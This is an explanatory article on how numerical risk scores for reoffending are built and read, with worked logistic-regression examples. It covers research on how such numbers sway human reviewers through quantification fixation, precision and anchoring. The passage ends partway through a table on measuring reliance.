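# How numerical risk scores shape human decisions, and what a reviewer must understand about a score

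## What is a risk score, and how is it made?

A risk score is a number, calculated by a fixed rule from recorded facts about a case, that estimates the chance of a later event or ranks cases by that chance. Courts and probation services use risk scores to predict reoffending, child-protection agencies to predict harm to a child, hospitals to predict illness or death, and lenders to predict default. The score rarely determines the decision alone. The reviewer is the person who reads the score and then makes, recommends or checks the decision.

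Risk scoring is older than the current interest in algorithms. According to The Conversation's *A 'black box' AI system has been influencing criminal justice decisions*, the Parole Board in England and Wales introduced a score in 1976 that estimated the probability of a new conviction within two years of release. Its modern counterpart is OASys, the Offender Assessment System, which prisons and probation services have used since 2001. Computer Weekly's *UK MoJ crime prediction algorithms raise serious concerns* reports, based on documents obtained by the pressure group Statewatch, that OASys was used for 9,420 reoffending assessments in one week of January 2025.

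### From past cases to a percentage

The builders of a score start with people whose later history they already know. They might take several thousand people who began probation supervision some years ago, and note what each person's file said at the start and whether a particular event, called the target, followed. The target has to be an event that leaves a record, such as a new conviction within two years. The base rate is the share of a population in which the target occurs.

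Builders next measure how strongly each recorded fact was associated with the target. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 people who had work, no earlier convictions and no recorded drug misuse had a new conviction within two years and 900 did not, so the odds were 100 to 900, or 0.111. Of another 1,000 people, who differed only in that their files recorded drug misuse, 164 had a new conviction and 836 did not, so the odds were 0.196, about 1.77 times as high. The weight for drug misuse is the natural logarithm of 1.77, which is 0.57. Builders use logarithms so that they can add weights instead of multiplying odds.

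Real files don't fall into such clean groups, since people with a drug problem are also more likely to be out of work and to have earlier convictions. Builders therefore estimate all the weights together, most often by logistic regression. The computer starts with trial weights and calculates a probability p of the target event for each person in the data. It then multiplies together p for everyone who had the event and 1 − p for everyone who did not. It adjusts the weights until this product, which is the probability of the recorded outcomes given the chosen facts, is as large as possible.

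Suppose a probation service uses a score made this way, with a new conviction within two years as its target. One of its officers has to decide how closely to supervise a man whose file records drug misuse, earlier convictions and unemployment.

| Step | Weight | Running total | Risk at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10% |
| Drug misuse | +0.57 | −1.63 | 16% |
| Earlier convictions | +0.60 | −1.03 | 26% |
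| Unemployment | +0.37 | −0.66 | 34% |

The starting value is the logarithm of the odds for people with none of the three facts (100 to 900 again). The logistic formula turns the total into a probability, with e standing for the constant 2.718:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) = 1 / (1 + e^0.66) = 1 / 2.93 = 0.34

Without the entry for drug misuse, the total would be −1.23 and the result 23%, which is 11 percentage points lower. For a man with a job and no earlier convictions, the same entry would raise the result by only 6 points, from 10% to 16%. The weight is the same for both men, but its effect in percentage points depends on everything else in the file, so a reviewer cannot assign a fixed number of points to drug misuse.

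Nobody can score below 10% on this tool, because its three facts can only add to the starting value. The formula also never yields exactly 0% or 100%, however many facts it uses.

Many tools in daily use are cruder. Staff give each answer a whole number of points, add them up, and look up the total in a table that shows how often earlier people with that total had the event.

### What 34% means

About 34 in 100 people with these recorded facts had a new conviction within two years, and about 66 did not. This reading depends on the score's calibration, which is how closely its stated risks match observed rates. It also describes a group of people whose files share the same three entries. *A Clinical Feasibility Study of the Forensic Psychiatry and Violence Oxford (FoVOx)* therefore describes the output of statistical tools as a population-based percentage chance of reoffending.

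The 34% figure does not reflect what this man intends. Another man with the same three entries gets the same score, even if one of them has resolved to stop offending and the other is planning a burglary. The score also does not explain why people offend. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* compares the method to insurance because both use fixed rules to link measurable facts to an outcome, rely only on the strength of the correlation, and make no attempt to model what connects the two. The weight of 0.37 for unemployment means that unemployed people had new convictions more often than employed people whose files were otherwise alike. It does not show whether finding this man a job would lower his risk, or by how much.

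### Probability, rank, band and recommendation

A tool may give the reviewer a rank, a risk band or a recommended action instead of a probability. Each of these depends on something besides the man's file.

| Output | What the officer might see | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 34% chance of a new conviction within two years | His recorded facts and the weights |
| Rank | Eighth tenth (decile) of the caseload, if 73% of the others score lower | Who else is in the caseload |
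| Risk band | "Medium", if that band runs from 30% to 59% | Where the agency has put its thresholds |
| Recommended action | An appointment every two weeks | What the agency has decided to do with people in that band |

A change in the base rate can make a score's probabilities wrong without changing how it ranks people. Suppose reconviction becomes rarer and the odds fall by half for everybody. The starting value should then drop by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which would bring the man's total to −1.35 and his risk to 21%. An agency using the old weights would still report 34%. His rank would not change, because everyone else's odds would also have halved.

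Falling base rates are a problem for these tools. Weber, Schnyder and colleagues (2025), in *The key role of base rates*, reviewed 102 studies of four well-established instruments and noted that recidivism has declined in many countries in recent decades. They recommend that assessors rely mainly on the percentile rank and treat the expected reoffending rates in a tool's manual with caution, because base rates also differ between countries and samples.

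The drawback of this advice is that a rank alone does not show the officer how likely the event is. When the event is rare, it will never occur for most people ranked near the top. Weber and colleagues estimated that of every 100 people whom a tool classed as "high risk" for a sexual offence, only about 3 to 13 would commit one that entered the records. For the same label applied to offending of any kind, the figure was about 34 to 38. A reviewer who gets a rank therefore also needs the base rate, preferably a recent one from the same place.

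A band adds a threshold, the score at which the label or the recommended action changes. If the agency raised the threshold between low and medium risk from 30% to 35%, the man would become low risk even though nothing in his file had changed. The data cannot show where the threshold belongs. *Prediction of reoffending risk in men convicted of sexual offences*, which presents tools that report probabilities, argues that what counts as high risk depends on the setting and on the resources for supervision. A probation service that can restrict where a person goes might accept a risk that would be too high if nobody supervised that person.

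Some risk bands are not based on a percentage. With a structured clinical instrument, a professional works through a set list of considerations and rates the risk as low, medium or high. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* warns against interpreting these categories as probabilities of reoffending, and contrasts them with the output of actuarial tools, which predict a probability from items associated with recidivism. A "medium" looks the same from either kind of tool, and an officer can tell which kind produced it only from the tool's documentation.

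A recommended action is the furthest removed from the prediction because it also includes a policy on how to respond to the risk. American courts use the Public Safety Assessment when they decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. Chohlas-Wood, of the Stanford Computational Policy Lab, explains that the tool uses the defendant's age, history of misconduct and other factors to produce separate scores for the risk of a new crime, a new violent crime and a failure to appear in court. A decision-making framework then converts these scores into recommended release conditions, which are stricter for higher scores. Judges can disregard the recommendation if they find it too strict or too lax.

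An override is a decision that departs from the score or its recommendation. A judge may override because she thinks the risk estimate is wrong, perhaps because the file lacks something important. Or she may accept the estimate but object to the conditions that the framework attaches to it. In that case she is disputing a policy, and statistical evidence about the tool's accuracy is irrelevant to her reasons.

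### Why agencies adopted scores

The case for scores goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. His *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies that compared the predictions of trained professionals with those of a statistical rule. In all but one, the rule did as well or better. Grove and colleagues' *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies on health and human behaviour, found that rules were about 10% more accurate on average. The rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the professionals did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, roughly half, neither had a substantial advantage.

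Criminal justice agencies had a more pressing reason to adopt risk scores. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* reports that clinical assessments of dangerousness lost credibility in the 1970s and 1980s, when studies showed that psychiatrists had often classed people as dangerous who then did nothing violent. According to the same paper, the usual claim that modern instruments simply predict better than practitioners is too optimistic.

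For a long time the research behind that claim was poor. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the existing systematic reviews and found that none had directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgments, which professionals make without following a set procedure. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious methodological limitations. Many used legal or administrative decisions in place of professional judgments. These are a bad substitute because a parole board, for example, considers more than the chance of a new offence.

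A newer meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), fixes much of this by including only direct comparisons. It covers 31 studies with 45,673 risk judgments. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than the professionals did, and the result held after accounting for risk of bias and across different populations and settings. The direction of the difference now looks fairly secure, though statistical significance doesn't establish its size.

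Risk scores also appealed because they could make decisions more consistent. Chohlas-Wood reports a simulation by Jung and colleagues, who studied one undisclosed jurisdiction where judges' release rates ran from about 50% to almost 90%. Following a checklist with two items, the defendant's age and the number of earlier failures to appear, would have made decisions more uniform and led to 30% fewer people being detained, with no corresponding rise in misconduct before trial. The simulation assumes that judges would have followed the checklist's recommendations.

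Much of this evidence has a similar limitation, because it compares a rule working alone with a professional working alone. In most agencies, a professional reads the rule's output and then decides, so the accuracy of the decisions depends on how the score affects the professional's judgment.

### The 20% floor in Poland

Poland's prisons have recently introduced a risk score called PSORR, whose lowest possible value has started a public argument. The name is short for *Pogłębiony System Oceny Ryzyka Recydywy*, roughly "in-depth system for assessing the risk of recidivism". In *REWOLUCYJNY SYSTEM PSORR-PL*, the Polish Prison Service (Służba Więzienna) reported on a conference in February 2025 that reviewed the first year of use, and promised more precise and more objective planning of work with prisoners. Before PSORR, a prisoner's case officer wrote the forecast of reoffending, and its quality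 varied with the officer's experience and available time.

The daily Rzeczpospolita has described the procedure. Staff assess everyone serving a sentence of at least three months, first within three months of admission or of the judgment becoming final, and again before decisions such as a first pass or conditional release. The case officer, a psychologist and a security officer answer independently. The program combines fixed facts, such as earlier convictions and age at first conflict with the law, with changeable ones, such as finances, addiction and behaviour. The result lies between 20% and 100% and does not bind the courts. Tomasz Huminiak, a judge in Opole who heads a division for prison matters, told the newspaper that the descriptive part of the report is often more useful to a court than the percentage bars, because it shows what data went in.

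Monika Gorząch, a defence lawyer, objects that the score will not fall below 20% however hard a prisoner tries, and says she has clients whose risk she is sure is zero. Paweł Kobes, a specialist in prison law at the University of Warsaw, replies that the risk is never zero for someone whose earlier circumstances have already led to prison and who has lived there among other convicts.

Both of them treat the 20% as a probability, but it may not be one. If it is, about 20 in 100 prisoners with the best possible result go on to have the target event, much as the invented score above has a floor of 10%. Kobes's point would not justify a figure that high, since a risk can be above zero and still be far below 20%. Reading the result as a probability is doubtful anyway, because 100% would then mean that reoffending was certain. A range of 20 to 100 would also result if raters gave every item one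 to five points and the program expressed the sum as a percentage of the maximum. This is conjecture, but on such a scale 20% would be the lowest possible score and would not show how many people reoffend.

Outsiders cannot check, and the newspaper's description of the scale includes neither the event being predicted nor the period covered. In December 2025 the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish organisation, asked the justice minister for the source code, the full list of factors, their weights and the false positive and false negative rates. It received no answer and complained to an administrative court at the end of July 2026. According to Spider's Web's *Tajny algorytm decyduje o wolności więźniów. Rząd milczy, sprawa w sądzie* (2026), the foundation argues that prisoners and their lawyers cannot effectively contest a result without knowing how the program reaches it. Judges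 have a similar difficulty. Huminiak has seen PSORR produce a negative forecast for a prisoner whose own prison governor recommended a favourable decision, and in such cases he goes back to the data that staff entered.

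## Why can a number outweigh a description?

A probation officer who looks up the man with the 34% score will usually find other information about him in words. Suppose his file notes that he has moved away from the friends he used to offend with. The score does not account for the move, and nobody has put a number on it. The officer has to weigh the score and the move together, and critics of numerical evidence have long worried that the score will count for more simply because it is a number.

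### Tribe's argument

Laurence Tribe gave an influential version of this worry in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). He was responding to Finkelstein and Fairley, who wanted experts to help jurors apply Bayes' theorem, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

In their example, a man stands accused of stabbing his girlfriend. After hearing about the couple's quarrels, a juror puts the probability that he did it at 25%. An expert then testifies that a palm print on the knife resembles his, and that only one person in 1,000 has such a print. Finkelstein and Fairley assumed that the killer was certain to leave a print and that an innocent man's print could match only by coincidence. The theorem then gives:

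(0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.001) = 0.997

Tribe objected that a killer might wear gloves or wipe the knife, and that somebody might have planted the knife to frame the man. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the real killer would leave no matching print, and a 10% chance of a frame-up if the man is innocent:

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.101) = 0.75

The 99.7% therefore depended on leaving out possibilities that nobody could measure. Tribe generalised from cases like this one, and his argument runs as follows:

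1. Most decisions depend on some facts that people can express as numbers and on others that they can't, such as the risk of a frame-up or what the accused intended.
2. Numerical facts are easier to process, so decision-makers give them more weight than they deserve.
3. The facts that remain in words get too little weight.
4. A decision that puts numbers on only part of the evidence may therefore contain more errors than one that uses no numbers at all.

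The rest of the argument depends on the empirical claim that people give numerical facts too much weight. Even if that claim is true, the conclusion about errors needs separate evidence, because a number that gets too much weight can still improve a decision if it adds more information than people lose by neglecting everything else.

Tribe's evidence was a handful of cases. Finkelstein and Fairley, a legal scholar and a statistician, had overlooked the possibility of a frame-up. In People v. Collins, a California robbery trial, the prosecutor multiplied six assumed probabilities, such as one in four for a man with a moustache, and concluded that only one couple in 12 million would fit the witnesses' description. The jury convicted the accused couple, but the California Supreme Court reversed the verdict, partly because the witnesses might have been wrong or the robbers disguised. Jurors could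 not put a number on these possibilities, and the court thought they would be tempted to give the prosecutor's figure too much weight.

Such cases show that the error can happen, but not how often it does. In a footnote, Tribe allowed that a professional body with enough skill and time might overcome the tendency, though he thought a jury could not. Most reviewers of risk scores are professionals who see many of them, so his argument may apply less strongly to them.

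Saks and Kidd (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Adjudication*, replied that courts that exclude quantitative evidence leave their fact-finding exposed to the biases of intuitive judgment. This is a fair point, because reviewers without a score also make mistakes. Scores do harm overall only if reviewers decide worse with them than without them.

### Quantification fixation

In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) tested whether people give more weight to numbers in 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. They preregistered every experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. In the standard design, people chose between two options, each better on one attribute and worse on another. The researchers randomly chose which attribute to state as a number, and expressed the other in words, symbols or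 bars. People shifted towards whichever option was better on the numerical attribute, an effect the researchers call quantification fixation.

In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a $100 hotel with three stars and a $400 hotel with five. Half of them saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. 51.6% of people chose the better-rated hotel when the ratings were numbers, compared with 33.0% when the prices were numbers.

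Participants gave more weight to numbers than to verbal labels even when they could see what each label meant. This matters because a row of cash symbols might be harder to interpret than a price in dollars. Participants chose a conference venue from scores for transport connections and sustainability, with an on-screen key that matched "excellent" to 5, "moderate" to 3 and so on. They chose the better-connected venue 78.0% of the time when the connection scores were numbers, and 60.8% of the time when the sustainability scores were numbers. The effect also appeared with school grades, which some participants saw as "A" and others as "93–97%", so unfamiliar labels can't explain it either.

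In the most informative experiment, participants chose which of two software engineers to promote. One had a 95% likelihood of advancing through the ranks and a 70% likelihood of staying with the company. The other had likelihoods of 80% and 90%. Some participants read one or both likelihoods in words, again with a key ("almost certain" for 95%, "likely" for 70%).

| Attribute stated as a number | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
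|---|---|
| Advancement only | 44.2% |
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Retention only | 21.8% |

Choices did not differ significantly between the group that saw only words and the group that saw only numbers. Choices did shift when one attribute was presented as a number and the other was not. An officer with a percentage and a written note also has one piece of information as a number and another in words.

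Most of these experiments had no right answer, since preferring a cheap hotel isn't a mistake, but an experiment on hiring did. Participants saw how two workers had scored in a mathematics game and an angles game, hired one of them, and were paid according to that worker's results in a trivia quiz. The mathematics score better predicted quiz results. When the angles score was the one shown as a number, more people relied on it, and participants earned about 6% less on average. When the mathematics score was shown as a number, the same tendency led people towards the better choice. The harm from overweighting a number therefore depends on how informative it is compared with the information it displaces. If a risk score predicts better than anything else in the file, giving it some extra weight may do little harm.

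Chang and colleagues think that numbers get more weight because they are easier to compare. People can easily see that 95% exceeds 80% by 15 points, but they have to think harder about the gap between "almost certain" and "very good chance". The researchers tested this explanation by making the numbers harder to compare. Participants chose between two proposed parks, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. With scores such as 75/100 and 25/100, 84.1% chose the more beneficial park when benefit was given in numbers, and 75.0% did when efficiency was. When other participants saw the same values as 51/68 and 23/92, the shares were 72.7% and 78.4%, so people no longer gave more weight to the quality given in numbers.

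A further experiment tested who is most susceptible, using a nationally representative sample of 602 American adults. They chose which of two charities would receive a dollar, and again favoured the one that did better on the numerical attribute. The researchers measured both objective numeracy (skill with numbers) and subjective numeracy (how capable and comfortable people feel with numbers). The effect grew by about ten percentage points for each extra point on the six-point scale of subjective numeracy, while objective numeracy made no significant difference. Feeling at ease with numbers seems to make people more susceptible, but this evidence is weaker than that from the park experiment. The researchers could not assign numeracy at random, and people who feel comfortable with numbers may differ in other ways.

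The evidence counted against two other explanations. People didn't seem to take a number as a hint that an attribute matters, because about three quarters of those choosing a restaurant considered cost more important than travel time, whichever of the two was numerical. Precision didn't seem to explain the effect either, since the effect persisted when the price appeared as a range of $25 to $45 instead of $35. Quantification fixation also differs from anchoring, the pull of a number on a later estimate, because these participants made choices rather than estimates.

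It is uncertain how far the findings apply to risk scores. Most participants were paid online survey takers who spent two or three minutes on the task, and none was an official reviewing a case. They also usually compared two options, whereas an officer often has to judge one person without a comparison. The *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”* report an experiment that partly addresses this last concern. People saw a single hotel, either expensive or cheap, and said whether they would book it. For the expensive hotel, 72.4% said yes when its rating was given as a number, compared with 40.2% when its price was given as a number. For the cheap hotel, the format made no difference.

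A bigger difference from casework is that the words in these experiments usually had a numerical equivalent, so participants could look up "likely" and find 70%. The officer can't look up how much it should count that a man has left his old friends. The officer might neglect the note even more for that reason, or might consider it the most telling fact in the file. Chang and colleagues also suggest that people may deliberately give numbers less weight when quantifying something feels distasteful, as it can in moral decisions. It could well feel distasteful in decisions about someone's liberty or a child's safety.

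### Are exact figures more convincing?

Precision might add to a number's influence, though a number can outweigh words without being precise. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) proposed that people take exact figures as a sign of the speaker's confidence. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, they asked 187 undergraduates to judge how sure other people had been of their answers to a set of questions, and the students attributed more confidence to people who gave answers such as "2,611 miles" than to those who said "2,600 miles". In a second experiment, 163 people played a game in which they guessed prices with suggestions from an audience. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* reports that they clearly preferred advisers who suggested figures like $63 to those who suggested $60.

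This inference is reasonable when a person makes the estimate. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that when people made estimates under uncertainty, the more precise estimates tended to be more accurate and stated with more confidence. People tend to round when they are unsure. But software prints as many digits as its designer chose, regardless of the quality of the data. The formula for the invented score can turn the man's total into 34.07% as easily as into 34%, so the two extra digits are not evidence of how reliable the estimate is.

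Extra digits do not always make a risk estimate more persuasive, though. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011) asked 3,422 American adults to use a mock calculator for the lifetime risk of kidney cancer. The calculator gave each participant a randomly chosen result near 2%, with up to three decimal places. Of those who saw a whole number, 52% found it highly believable, compared with 42% to 45% of those who saw decimals. About ten minutes later, 93% recalled the whole number exactly, compared with 43% for the figure with three decimals. Nearly everyone in all groups remembered the approximate size of the risk.

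The effects on belief were small, and the scenario was hypothetical. When participants compared the estimate with a second one that had a different number of decimals, 80% found the two equally believable. Among those who saw a difference, more people chose the figure with fewer decimals as more believable, but more chose the one with extra decimals as more accurate and scientific.

A distance or a price has an exact value that an expert might know, so a precise answer suggests knowledge. But nobody knows a person's lifetime risk of kidney cancer to three decimal places. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* suggests that people may take precision as a sign of expertise unless they think it is unwarranted, which fits both results. *Context, precision, and social perception* reports two experiments in which the setting strongly affected people's impressions of a speaker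 who used exact or approximate numbers.

People also don't seem to need a single exact figure to trust advice. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* reports 11 studies in which participants rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure" but not for giving ranges or probabilities. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that in 11 of 12 studies, people followed numerical advice at least as often when it included a confidence interval as when it didn't.

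An agency that reports 34.07% instead of 34% therefore may not be believed more, and its officers will find the figure harder to remember. Going by these studies, whether the agency uses a number or words matters more than how many digits it reports.

### False precision

Some officials avoid percentages because they fear making their judgments seem more rigorous than they are, but verbal descriptions can also mislead. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker et al., 2018) recounts that in 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were favourable.

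Friedman and colleagues tested whether exact probabilities contain useful information by analysing 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions covered events such as North Korea detonating a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers replaced the percentages with coarser values, equivalent to dividing the scale into two, three or seven verbal categories, and compared both versions with what happened. The coarser forecasts were consistently less accurate across a broad range of forecasters, regardless of their education or numeracy.

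Rounding loses information because it treats different probabilities as the same. If a forecaster used one label for the whole middle third of the scale, 34% and 66% would get the same description, even though the first event is unlikely and the second is likely. Friedman and colleagues have good evidence that such differences are often real, at least when people forecast many events with clear outcomes. They did not test whether readers give the percentages suitable weight, and people can give too much weight even to an informative forecast.

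*Precision of Sets of Forecasts* defines the precision of a set of forecasts as the point beyond which any further digits are only noise. An agency could look for this point in its own risk scores by using past cases with known outcomes. It would round the scores to the nearest whole percentage, then to the nearest five and ten, and see when the predictions become less accurate. If rounding doesn't reduce accuracy, the digits it removed were false precision.

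The invented score shows both kinds of digit. It uses three yes-or-no facts, so it can produce only eight results. Someone whose file records drug misuse and unemployment gets 22.1%, and someone with earlier convictions and unemployment gets 22.6%. Suppose the builders had data on 1,000 people of each kind. Chance alone would typically shift an observed rate near 22% by about 1.3 percentage points in either direction, so the half-point gap is false precision and gives them no grounds for saying that the second person is riskier. The man's 34% is about 12 points above both, far more than chance would normally produce. Describing all three people as "medium risk" would discard information the officer could use.

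The last digits of 34.07% are even less justified. The builders rounded the weights to two decimal places, and a change of 0.01 in the total moves the result by about 0.2 percentage points. The score can support a whole percentage at most, and it might not support even that if the builders had only a few hundred cases.

A precise number can also mislead when every digit is justified, if the reader takes it to measure more than it does. In Collins, even a correct figure of one in 12 million would have been the chance that a randomly chosen couple fitted the description, not the chance that the accused couple were innocent. If the robbers could have been any of 24 million couples, about two couples would fit, and each would have about a one in two chance of being innocent.

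### Evidence that people underuse numbers

Much research suggests that people often give statistics too little weight. In a problem devised by Kahneman and Tversky, 85% of the taxis in a city are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies the colour correctly 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. Out of 100 taxis, this witness would say "blue" for 12 of the 15 blue ones and 17 of the 85 green ones. The probability that the taxi was blue is therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%. The most common answer is 80%, which ignores the 15% base rate.

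Finkelstein and Fairley had similarly found in an informal survey that most respondents would have arrived at a higher probability of guilt with Bayes' theorem than without it. In their view, jurors who hear about a rare palm print need help because they give it too little weight, which is the opposite of what Tribe feared.

Mock jurors may also accept a statistic and still refuse to act on it. Tribe discussed a hypothetical lawsuit over an accident with a blue bus, in which the defendant owned 80% of the blue buses. In *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability*, Wells (1992) gave people versions of this case. They put the probability that the company's bus was responsible at about 80%, but few of them held the company liable. Many more held it liable when a witness who was right about 80% of the time identified the bus. It is debatable whether this counts as underuse of the statistic. Tribe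 thought that statistics alone should not win a case unless the party relying on them could explain why it had no evidence about the particular event.

People resist numbers about themselves too, even when they remember them. *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information*, a systematic review, covers two studies that asked participants what risk they had been told and what they believed their risk to be. In one, only 19 of the 102 people who remembered their figure put their own risk within half a percentage point of it, and most thought their risk was higher. In the other, what participants remembered matched what they believed 45% of the time. However, these participants had a personal reason to worry, and they knew things about their own health that the calculation may have missed.

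A single story can influence people more than statistics do. In an experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), people who read about one hungry girl gave about twice as much to charity as people who read figures on hunger affecting millions. A third group read both and gave only slightly more than those who read the figures alone. The meta-analysis *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (Freling et al., 2020) found that stories tend to have more influence than statistics when people are emotionally engaged, for example by a severe threat or a risk to their own health. Statistics tend to have more influence when people are less engaged.

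These results conflict with quantification fixation less than they appear to, partly because the researchers used different standards of comparison. Chang and colleagues compared the weight people give a fact stated in numbers with the weight they give the same fact stated in words. Studies of base rates compare people's answers with the answer from Bayes' theorem. People could give a statistic more weight than an equivalent phrase and still give it less than the theorem requires.

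A number probably also has more influence when it is easy to use. Participants in the promotion experiment could compare 95% with 80% at a glance, but the 15% in the taxi problem is useful only to someone who knows how to combine it with the witness's 80%. The park experiment supports this explanation, since awkward fractions were enough to remove the advantage of numbers. A risk score is easy to use because the formula has already combined the facts. An officer who wants to adjust it for something outside the formula has a much harder task, and may leave the 34% as it is.

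People may also give a number more weight when it seems to describe the particular case they are judging. In the taxi problem, those who answer 80% use the figure for the witness and ignore the proportion of blue taxis in the city. A risk score, like that proportion, is a statistic about a group, but a report that prints "risk of reconviction: 34%" under a man's name makes it look like a fact about him. People might therefore be less likely to neglect the score than other base rates. This is conjecture, but an experiment could test it by giving some officers the percentage under the man's name and others the sentence "34 in 100 people with these recorded facts had a new conviction".

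Finally, the competing information in Chang and colleagues' experiments consisted of dull labels, stars and bars, with no account of a person's life. Their findings suggest that a score of 34% will count for more than a brief note that the man has moved away from his friends. They give much less reason to expect the score to outweigh a victim's detailed description of his last offence, because people tend to prefer vivid accounts of harm to statistics.

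## Is following a score anchoring, or learning from it?

Suppose the probation officer reads the man's file before she sees his score, and estimates his risk at 20%. She then sees the 34% and changes her estimate to 30%. She may have learned from the score, since it draws on many past cases. But she may also have moved closer to it than she should have. Her estimate would be 30% either way, so researchers need other evidence to tell learning from anchoring.

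### Arbitrary numbers

A number anchors a later estimate only if it moves the estimate further than the information in the number justifies. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring in 1974 with a wheel of numbers from 0 to 100, which they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants watched the wheel spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, and then estimated the percentage (recounted in Collins, 2025, *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*). Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. Participants presumably took the spin to be random, so they had no reason to let it affect their answers.

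Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number, adjust towards a plausible answer and stop too soon. But Collins cites an argument by Griffiths and colleagues (2015) that stopping early can be the best strategy once the effort of further thinking is taken into account.

Mussweiler and Strack proposed a different mechanism, selective accessibility, in which people who consider whether the anchor is correct recall facts that fit it. An officer who wonders whether the man's risk is really 34% would then think of his unemployment and convictions more readily than his move away from his old friends. Frederick and Mochon suggested that a number may instead change how people use the response scale. In that case, the officer would state a higher percentage without thinking the man any riskier, and her decision might not change.

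Anchoring also affects legal professionals. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) asked them to throw a pair of dice, loaded to give either a low or a high total, before sentencing a shoplifter in a hypothetical case. Those who threw the low total chose sentences of about five months on average, and those who threw the high total chose about eight. A meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues (2021) also found an anchoring effect across experiments on legal decisions.

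A validated risk score differs from a dice roll because it contains information about the case. The dice total is unrelated to what the shoplifter did, so it should not influence the decision. People who score 34% on a well-calibrated tool have new convictions more often than people who score 10%, so an officer who ignored the difference would be making a mistake. The dice study shows that an irrelevant number can sway professionals, but not how much influence an informative one should have.

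### How far should the officer move?

Researchers measure movement towards a score with the weight on advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the score that the final estimate covers:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (score − first estimate)

The officer's weight is (30 − 20) / (34 − 20) = 10/14, or 0.71. It would be 0 if she had ignored the score and 1 if she had adopted it.

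Whether 0.71 is too much depends on how accurate she and the score are. Suppose that across many cases her errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the score's errors have one of 10. Suppose also that neither is too high or too low on average, and that the errors are independent, so that the score is no more likely to be too high when she is. If she puts a weight of w on the score, the variance of her final error (the square of its standard deviation) is:

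(1 − w)² × 20² + w² × 10²

This is smallest when w = 20² / (20² + 10²) = 400/500 = 0.8. The standard deviation of her final error is then about 9 points, lower than hers or the score's alone. With that weight, she would have said 31%. By this benchmark, she gave the score slightly too little weight when she said 30%, even though she moved most of the way towards it.

Assuming independence overstates how much weight the officer's own estimate deserves, because her estimate and the score are both based on the same file and will tend to have the same errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the score would be 1, and her own estimate would add nothing. The best weight on the score is lower if she is more accurate, for instance because she knows something important that the score omits.

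Nobody can observe one person's true risk, so nobody can measure these errors case by case. An agency could still estimate the best weight from past cases. It would combine officers' first estimates with the scores in various proportions and see which combination came closest to the actual outcomes.

People tend to move too little toward advice. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), it is generally rational to move about halfway (a weight of about 0.5) toward independent, well-intentioned advice, but people move only about 30% of the way on average. The benchmark above gives a weight of 0.5 when the adviser and the person advised are equally accurate.

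The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the score, and when the two are close, a tiny revision can produce a very large weight. Researchers therefore often exclude cases where they differ by less than five points. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't record the direction of movement. If the officer had reacted against the score and lowered her estimate from 20% to 13%, the standard formula would give −0.5, but this version would give 0.25, as if she had relied on the score a little.

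### What would show bias

A high weight on advice doesn't prove that the score changed the officer's estimate. She may have changed it because she read the file a second time. Researchers can rule this out by varying the score at random. They might show half the officers a score of 24% for the man and the other half a score of 44%, with everything else the same. If the two groups' average final estimates differed by 14 points, the score must have caused the difference, and its weight would be 14/20, or 0.7.

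That still wouldn't show bias if the officers had good reason to think the number came from a validated tool. The evidence of bias would be stronger if they knew the number was arbitrary, or if giving it less weight would have made their estimates more accurate.

Researchers can also compare how much people rely on good and bad scores. A common standard is that reliance is appropriate when a person follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this standard leads to contradictions. If a tool is right 90% of the time and the officer cannot spot its errors, she should always follow it. All her mistakes will then come from accepting wrong advice, and they will count as over-reliance under this standard.

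Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Their method separates following a tool too often (or too rarely) from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose an officer and a tool make opposite yes-or-no predictions about 100 people, so exactly one of them is right each time. The tool is right in 45 of 50 routine cases, but in only 15 of the other 50, where the file contains something important that the tool leaves out.

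| What the officer does | Cases in which she follows the tool | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 100 | 60 |
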